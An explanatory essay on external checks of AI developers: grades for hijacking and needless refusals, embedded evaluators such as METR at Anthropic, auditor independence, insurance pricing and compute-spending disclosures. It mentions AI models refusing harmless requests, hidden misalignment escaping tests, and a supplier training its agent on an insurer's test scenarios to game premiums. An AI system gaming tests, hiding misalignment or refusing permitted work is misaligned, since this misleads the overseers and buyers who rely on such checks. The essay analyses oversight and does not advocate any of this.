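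In practice, this process often stops early. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* notes that sellers tend to publish favourable facts and hide others, and that makers of healthier food are more likely to add nutrition labels voluntarily. The process also depends on buyers knowing that a seller could have obtained a result cheaply. AIUC-1 is so new that a good supplier may not have applied, so buyers can't yet treat a missing certificate as a bad sign. Because a certificate has no grades, a supplier that far exceeds the standard gets the same badge as one that barely meets it.

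The scheme most like the restaurant cards would test every leading AI model, whether or not its developer agreed. An independent tester would choose the tests, repeat them after each major update and publish separate grades for hijacking, harmful answers and needless refusals. A model that refused many harmless requests would then get a worse grade for needless refusals, even as its grade for harmful answers improved. But outside testers can't examine a model before its release unless the developer gives them access, and buyers would learn little from even good tests about hidden misalignment or the chance of a catastrophe.

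Buyers would also need to see the grades when choosing a model. Developers already compare prices and capabilities on services such as Vercel's, so the service could also show a random half of them a grade for resistance to hijacking. If that half moved more of its spending to safer models of similar price and ability, the label would be working. The service could then repeat the trial with a grade for refusing to help criminals. If developers responded only to the hijacking grade, labels would be a good way to help them protect themselves, but regulators would need another way to protect everyone else.

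## Would outside audits, insurance and published spending help?

A rating has to be simple enough for buyers to use, so it leaves out most of what an expert would want to know. Someone working at an AI developer could find out much more, such as whether a filter is actually running or whether researchers trained a model on material very close to its safety test. Outside auditors could inspect and report on these things. Insurers could base premiums on what auditors find, and developers could publish how they divide their computing power between capability and safety.

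### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, which testers who arrive just before a launch cannot do, and they can follow the decisions about its release and question staff directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

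Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices the following month. They have company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator.

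METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how its models are built, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

These terms explain how Anthropic could remove so much evidence from METR's November assessment of its research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the points where METR was unsure.

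Audits can still find problems that no score would show. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found flaws in a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its model couldn't automate research. The sample was small, the answer options were crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. Other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low, so the verdict alone doesn't show the problems the audit found.

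Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can check their work. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. Published evidence also helps other developers, who learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult.

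Cotra doubts that verifying companies' claims should come first. Their claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. On this view, an auditor who checks whether a company has kept its promises may be checking the wrong things, and would do more good by investigating the danger directly.

### Who counts as independent

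Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture, the evaluator Anthropic is funding, doesn't fit that description very well. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that no organisation has deployed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more widely. Anthropic says the money should come from a shared fund or a government, but that neither arrangement exists yet.

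METR is more financially independent. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) says that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies.

However, Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff were held to the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit somebody they have lived with or dated. METR is also small. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but it can withdraw METR's access at any time, which a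 bank can't do to its examiners.

METR's record counts against some of this criticism. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and by October Anthropic had given it more access. But METR had agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, so the disagreement did Anthropic little harm. The arrangement would face a much harder test if METR concluded that a finished model was too dangerous to release, just as a rival was about to launch its own.

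### Six auditors and four levels

Other developers will soon have auditors as well. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement sets dates for voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the December deadline, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

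An outside audit could mean a week of testing or years of unrestricted access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, much as outside testers do today. At the fourth, they check a company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes outside audits. The institute recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

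The levels grade the audit rather than the company, so a developer with serious faults could have a very thorough audit, and a careful one could have a superficial audit that finds nothing. A bank told that a developer "passed an independent audit" should therefore ask about the audit's level before its result. METR's work at Anthropic falls well short of the highest level despite the unusual access, because Anthropic controls that access and decides what METR must leave out.

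Audits of different companies are also hard to compare unless the auditors use similar methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that an auditor who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software that turns it into an agent. If one auditor tests the bare model and another the complete agent, a difference between their findings could come entirely from this difference in method.

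### What staff can tell an auditor

An auditor with full access to a company's computers still depends on the company's staff to know which of several million records are worth reading. A dispute at OpenAI shows how delicate this reliance can be.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, although talking to METR was the job. In a letter,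 the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is the sensitive information itself. OpenAI is entitled to protect some secrets even from an evaluator, and a well-meaning researcher could share too much. But if colleagues believe that talking to METR can get them fired, they will say less to the next evaluator, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

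The dispute suggests that an auditor's independence also depends on protecting the employees who talk to the auditor. Employees need written rules about what they may share, and someone outside the company needs to decide whether they broke them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on risk. That is generous, but it wouldn't protect an employee if the company later decided they had shared too much.

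### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have an audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories.

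When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that auditors under the old system had been reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. Auditors reported that 7% of factories were breaking the limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), but the true figure was 59%.

For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it didn't.

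The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If pollution follows a bell curve, that is enough to move a factory from being dirtier than 50% of its peers to being dirtier than about 42%. The researchers hadn't changed the pollution limits or the fines, so the improvement came from making the audits honest.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than the pay or the repeated readings. The table compares the two systems in Gujarat with the arrangements at Anthropic.

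| Audit | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, experiment | Chance | A central pool | Engineers who repeat some readings |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard yet |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors and government grants | Readers, using what Anthropic lets METR publish |

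AI developers could copy much of the experiment. The six companies could pay into a fund, and an independent body could assign an evaluator to each company. The body could also have a second team repeat a random fifth of the work. But only a few organisations can assess the most capable AI models, whereas Gujarat had plenty of engineers who could measure smoke. Evaluators who changed companies each year would also have to learn a new company's systems each time. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

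Random checks work best on facts that a second person can verify. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, and a second evaluator could confirm that a filter was running in March or recount the survey answers. Checking whether an auditor was right to call the risk of catastrophe "low" is much harder, so nobody could fairly pay a bonus for accuracy on that judgment.

### How insurance could put a price on risk

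An auditor who wrongly approves a dangerous system may lose only some reputation, while an insurer who covers that system has to pay for the damage. Kvist, Dattani and Wang (2025) base their argument in *Underwriting Superintelligence* on this difference. They founded AIUC, the startup that certifies and insures AI agents, so they would profit if others accepted the argument.

They expect insurance, standards and audits to strengthen one another. Insurers want fewer claims, so they have a reason to find out which precautions work and write them into a standard. Auditors check whether a company meets the standard, and a company that does gets cheaper insurance. Fire and car insurers have done something similar. The company Benjamin Franklin helped to found in Philadelphia in 1752 inspected houses before insuring them against fire, and American car insurers pay for crash tests.

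In its simplest form, an insurance premium is

chance of a claim × average size of a claim × (1 + margin)

The margin covers the insurer's costs and profit. For example, a company that sells AI agents for handling customers' bills might have a 2% chance each year of a mistake that costs $5 million. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year, so with a 40% margin its premium is $140,000. If better safeguards reduce the chance to 0.5%, the premium falls to $35,000. The company saves $105,000 a year, so it should buy the safeguards if they cost less than that.

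This would make some safety visible, because a finance director can easily see $105,000. Customers and investors could also learn from premiums, if companies published them. If a developer pays twice as much as a similar rival for the same cover, an insurer with money at stake probably considers it riskier.

The first obstacle is that insurers have few past losses to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers 200 similar agents for a year and receives no claims. By the same arithmetic as for rare failures, it can rule out only claim rates above about 3/200, or 1.5% a year. The right premium for $5 million of cover, before adding a margin, could then be anything from almost nothing to $75,000. A car insurer can learn from millions of drivers whose habits change slowly. An insurer of AI agents would need several years of claims to narrow the range, and by then suppliers would have replaced the models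 inside those agents several times.

Insurers can partly replace data on past claims with tests, as AIUC does when it runs simulated attacks on an agent before insuring it. The premium then reflects the agent's risk only as well as the tests measure it. If a supplier trains its agent on the insurer's test scenarios, the premium will fall even though the risk may not, and the insurer may not discover this until claims arrive.

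### Ten thousand losses at once

A more serious obstacle is that many customers rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, about 100 businesses will claim, and the total will almost certainly be between $70 million and $130 million, so an insurer with $130 million available can safely cover them all.

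Now suppose every business uses the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw that affects them all. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but if the attack happens, the insurer owes $10 billion at once and goes bankrupt. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could manage a $400 million loss at one company but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

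Insurers cap their payouts, which weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. For example, a developer might have a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. If its policy pays up to $1 billion for either, then, ignoring the insurer's margin, $10 million of its premium covers the accident and only $1 million covers the disaster.

| Safeguard | Average harm it prevents | Saving on the premium |
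|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the accident | $5 million | $5 million |
| Halves the chance of the disaster | $2.5 billion | $500,000 |

The second safeguard does 500 times as much good, but the developer saves only a tenth as much by adopting it. The limit on what a policy pays has the same effect as the limit on what a company can lose. Insurance of this kind could make everyday AI products much safer while steering developers away from work on preventing catastrophes.

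Insurers also exclude some risks completely. In 2025 several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators to let them leave AI out of some business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A company's ordinary liability policy may therefore no longer cover a chatbot's mistakes.

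Insurance exclusions for AI could make the risk more visible, because a company that wants cover then has to buy it separately, and a specialist insurer will ask how safe the system is. But a company may choose to go without this cover.

Some specialist cover exists. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay if a company faces a claim because its AI performed worse than expected. For example, a policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. These products, like AIUC's policies, mostly cover failures that a customer would notice.

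Frontier developers have found less insurance than they might need. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than 0.01% of a $5 trillion disaster.

American nuclear plants have a partial solution. Each operator has to buy $500 million of private insurance for a reactor site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to worry about one another's safety. Friedman hopes shared liability would do the same for AI developers. But $16 billion is only about 0.3% of $5 trillion. The nuclear industry also knows much better than AI developers what a serious accident would look like.

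### Counting where the chips go

Insurers and auditors try to judge how dangerous a company's systems are. It would be easier to find out how much of its computing power the company devotes to making them safer. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that developers regularly publish this figure and have auditors check it, in reports it calls verified compute allocation disclosures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how to produce one.

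The company first logs everything that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records the job's owner, code and data, and which chips it used and when. It also records whether an AI agent started the job, since agents now do much of the research. For answers to customers, the log records the model, the amount of text, and whether the company later trained on any of it.

The company then converts the hours into a common unit, because chips differ greatly in speed. If a new chip does the work of 2.5 older ones, 1,000 hours on it count as 2,500. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company also estimates how many chips were idle because they were broken, spare or not yet in use.

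It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. Dean and Larsen give two invented examples, one for a company developing AI as fast as it can and one for a company that has deliberately slowed down.

| Use of computing power | At full speed | After slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
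| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't increase capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the figures. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the company used the computing power in the log as it says, and that it has no computing power outside the log. The second task may be harder, because a company could rent chips through a partner or use a rival's model for its research. Auditors could compare the log with the company's electricity bills and payments to suppliers, but they would have to know which suppliers to ask about.

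The company would also publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power. If a share f of that power really went to capability work, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears among the 30 is

1 − (1 − f)³⁰

The chance that a report includes at least one mislabelled project is 96% if a tenth of the computing power is mislabelled, but 45% if a fiftieth is. In the second case, the chance rises to 95% after five reports, or ten weeks. The reports help only if an expert can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

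### What counts as capability work

Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. InstructGPT would count, since training it on people's preferences made it more useful as well as more truthful. They admit the boundary is hard to define, but don't think the exact definition matters as long as a company can't use work that doesn't count as capability research to make its models much more capable.

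The strict definition makes cheating harder. If mixed work counted as safety, a developer could describe almost any improvement in reliability that way. But the definition could also discourage work that improves safety if governments or companies use the figures to limit capability research. Larsen and Dean suggest capping that research at 15% of a company's computing power. Under that cap, a project that makes agents both safer and more useful has to compete for chips with projects that only make them more useful, so a developer might drop it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue that accounting rules should leave less room for gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risks, but those two aims conflict here.

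Safety's share of spending can't be compared between companies without a common rule for counting mixed work. Anthropic's estimate of 6% leaves mixed work out, and a rival that included it could report a much higher figure while doing less safety work. One solution would be to publish mixed work as a third category. Readers could then calculate safety's share with and without it, though people would still argue about which projects belong there.

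### Six percentage points of doubt

Developers would have strong reasons to cheat if a disclosure affected regulation or their share price. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If the 6% is a share of a company's total computing power, a developer that reported using 20% for capability could be using 26%.

That would be accurate enough to check a promise to cut capability work from 66% to 20%, but nearly useless for checking a promise to increase safety research from 4% to 6%, because the possible error is larger than the whole safety budget. Published spending is therefore a better guide to whether a developer has slowed down than to whether it has become more careful.

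Some errors could occur without a deliberate lie, because staff who know that their company wants a high safety share will find reasons to describe their projects as safety work. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the figures where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports. A chief executive who could face a lawsuit would probably want someone inside the company to check the figures carefully. Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly because they consider it urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

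### Effort is not safety

The main objection to publishing spending figures is that they measure effort rather than results. A developer could use a tenth of its chips to rerun tests that its models always pass. A better method may also need less computing power. Anthropic's discovery that training on advice works with far less text would have appeared in a disclosure as a cut in safety work. Investors or regulators who rewarded developers for using a high percentage of their computing power on safety would penalize efficient research. The figures also leave out salaries and the cost of delaying a launch.

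Knowing how much a developer spends on safety is useful even when nobody can measure the results well. If two developers both say their models pose little risk, but one uses 15% of its computing power for safety research and the other 0.5%, an auditor has good reason to ask the second how it reached that conclusion. An auditor could also read project descriptions to judge whether the work addressed the serious risks, which the percentage alone can't show.

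Disclosures may be most useful to other developers. The five developers in the earlier example could keep one another investing in safety only if each noticed when another stopped. Rivals can't see each other's alignment, but with disclosures every two weeks they could see whether one of them had moved a large share of its chips back to capability research. They might respond by taking more risks, as developers do in some models of AI races when they know the race is close. But a developer that would slow down if it could trust the others has no comparable way of checking on them today.
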